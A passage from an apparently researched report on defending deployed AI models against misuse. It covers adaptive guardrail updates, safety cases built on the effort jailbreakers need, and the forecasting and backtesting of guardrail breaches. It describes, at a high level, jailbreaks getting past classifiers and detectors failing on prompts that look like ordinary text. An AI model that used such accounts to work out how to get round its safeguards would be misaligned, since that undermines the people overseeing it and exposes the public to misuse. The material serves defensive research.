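*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) instead looks for unfamiliar prompts and updates the guardrail when it finds them. It reached its best defence after a median of two training updates. However, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AdaptiveGuard's detector never fired on two of six new threats, because the prompts looked like ordinary text.

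Ming and colleagues describe a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update a guardrail for its customers. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, concentrating on cases where the current guardrail makes mistakes. The system then trains and tests a replacement.

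An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. When tested on requests for help with gambling, the original guardrail caught 43% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. The version trained on that threat caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. Between April and June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system had failed twice.

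The 16 hours include confirming the threat and preparing the examples, but not the time before anyone notices it. Sangfor's system learns mainly from threats that have already got past the guardrail, but it also searches for clusters of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in its training data, which could reveal a new kind of request earlier. A person has to approve each update, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system misleading examples.

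A deployer with several guardrails can also draw examples from prompts that got past the input classifier but whose answers the output classifier blocked. It could apply the proliferation method to these prompts and strengthen the input classifier before any attack gets through both. Peng and colleagues tested the method only on successful attacks, so its benefit for blocked ones is unknown.

### Using deployment evidence in a safety case

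A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could base one on the effort attackers need to get past its safeguards.

Paid testers first try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, while the developer records how many they obtain and how long it takes. It then estimates how much longer a real attacker would need. The calculation rests on this equation:

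p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker would make per day without guardrails, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the guardrails. p_guarded and p_unguarded give the chance of causing the harm after a given time. The equation means that guardrails make an attacker take longer to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would get five a day without guardrails, so the work would take 20 days, and guardrails add another 60. Of 100 people who try each year, 50 would persist for 20 days but only 5 for 80. If everyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of causing the harm, the guardrails reduce the expected number of people who cause it from 5 a year to 0.5. If a new jailbreak cuts the added time from 60 days to 5, and 40 people would persist for 25 days, the expected number rises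 to 4 a year.

The developer must therefore keep updating E(r) after release. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep attacking the system for months, searching the internet for new jailbreaks and even buying them on black markets. If the risk forecast for the coming month approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the guardrails or restrict access. In a simulation with illustrative figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within one month was fast enough.

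Anthropic has published some evidence on how much effort attackers need. In a public challenge with an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, each still needed at least three hours of active work to get the last. Anthropic notes that the classifiers it deployed are different and might be less robust.

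Clymer and colleagues measure effort mainly with testers, but a deployer could compare the testers' results with its own log. If real attackers achieve a severe breach after 10 hours while testers need 50, the estimate of E(r) is too high. Campaigns that attackers abandon without succeeding also provide evidence about the effort required, and survival analysis can include them.

The argument works poorly when an attacker needs only a few answers to cause harm, because the attacker could finish before the developer reacted. Several of its inputs, such as the number of would-be attackers, are educated guesses. A developer can choose pessimistic figures, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

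### Fixing a forecast and scoring it

A deployer can only tell whether its forecasts are any good if it writes them down before the outcome is known. The record must include the complete forecast and the judge's version. Otherwise, someone can later decide that a level 3 answer was close enough to count.

To test a method on past data, the deployer can run a rolling backtest:

1. Take the log as it stood at the end of week 10.
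2. Fit the forecast, set the alarm level, and predict week 11.
3. Compare the prediction with what happened in week 11.
4. Add week 11 to the data, predict week 12, and continue.

Piet and colleagues followed this pattern to detect jailbreaks, using each week's classifier to judge the next week's prompts. The first step is easy to get wrong. If a reviewer found a week 9 breach only in week 20, the week 10 forecast must not use it. The deployer must also set the alarm level using only data from earlier weeks, whereas GreyNoise's first definition of a spike used two weeks of later data. Recent weeks can look safer than they were because reviewers haven't yet found all the breaches, so the deployer should wait before scoring the forecasts for those weeks.

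The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For each forecast f, the outcome o is 1 if a breach happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of:

(f − o)²

A lower score is better, but almost every forecast looks excellent when the event is rare. The table uses the earlier 10,000 campaigns with 10 breaches. It assumes that the forecaster knows how often each alarm is right and that the deployer doesn't respond.

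| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement on a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every campaign | 0.001000 | −0.1% |
| Constant rate of 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0% |
| First check: 1.8% if flagged, 0.01% if not | 0.000984 | 1.5% |
| Both checks: 45% if flagged by both, 0.02% if not | 0.000637 | 36% |

Always predicting zero scores worse than always predicting the average rate, even though its score of 0.001 sounds impressive. Comparing each method with the constant average rate shows how much the method adds. In a backtest, that rate must also come only from earlier data. The comparison is noisy because there are so few breaches. If the two checks had caught one breach fewer, the 36% improvement would have been about 29%.

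The Brier score doesn't show whether a warning came early enough to be useful, so the deployer should also report the lead time between the alarm and the breach. An alarm ten hours before a breach leaves time to suspend an account, but not to complete a 16-hour update like Sangfor's. The most useful figure is the share of breaches with a lead time longer than the planned response takes. The deployer should report the false-alarm rate with it, because an alarm that is always on would also score well on this measure.

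### When the response prevents the breach

A successful response makes a correct forecast look too high. Suppose 100 campaigns each have a 40% chance of causing a breach, and the forecaster predicts 40% for each. If the deployer responds to all of them and halves the chance, about 20 breaches follow instead of 40, so the forecasts appear to be double the true risk.

The error can then spread to later forecasts. The log records the prevented breaches as failed attacks, so a model trained on it underestimates how dangerous the warning signs were. It gives lower probabilities next time, and the deployer may stop responding to campaigns that need a response.

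The campaigns that the deployer left alone will usually be the least worrying ones, so scoring only those doesn't solve this problem. For low-severity harms, the deployer could choose at random which alarms to act on. If it responded to 80 of the 100 campaigns, it would expect about 16 breaches among them and 8 among the other 20. The 40% breach rate without a response would support the forecast, and the 20% rate with one would show that responding halved the risk. The deployer needs this estimate of r to set the cost threshold, and would otherwise have to guess it.

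Twenty campaigns are too few for a precise answer, since eight breaches among them are consistent with a true breach rate from about 19% to 64%. A deployer also can't justify leaving an attacker alone when a breach could kill people.

In those cases, testers can continue the campaign on an isolated copy of the system. Clymer and colleagues do something similar to measure the effect of bans. They tell testers when the system would have banned them, add the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, and let them continue. A deployer could give testers the attacker's last prompts and the same number of further attempts. The result would depend on how closely the testers' skill matched the attacker's, but it would give some evidence of what the response prevented.

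The forecaster can also record two probabilities of failure at the start, one assuming the deployer responds and one assuming it doesn't. The live outcome tests the forecast whose assumption turned out to be true, and the continued campaign gives a rough test of the other.

### What deployers have published

No deployer appears to have published a backtest of breach forecasts on its production logs. Ming and colleagues used live traffic, but they measured how well an updated guardrail recognised threats, not whether anyone had predicted them. Anthropic's time-ordered test used prompts from paid attackers. OpenAI compared forecasts with live traffic, but it was forecasting its models' own bad behaviour in ordinary conversations.

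The closest example is a forecast by Anthropic. In May 2025, the company predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Anthropic reviewed the forecast in February 2026 and reported that it knew of no day when such a jailbreak had been available.

This result is encouraging, but it is a weak test of forecasting skill. The prediction was an upper limit, so finding no jailbreaks couldn't contradict it, and Anthropic could count only the jailbreaks it knew about. The forecast also came from a general assessment of the guardrails rather than a log of failed attempts.

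Piet and colleagues used public data because privacy restrictions prevented them from testing on AI companies' own traffic. But a company can run the test internally and publish the number of campaigns, the Brier scores, the lead times and the comparison with a constant rate without releasing any prompts.
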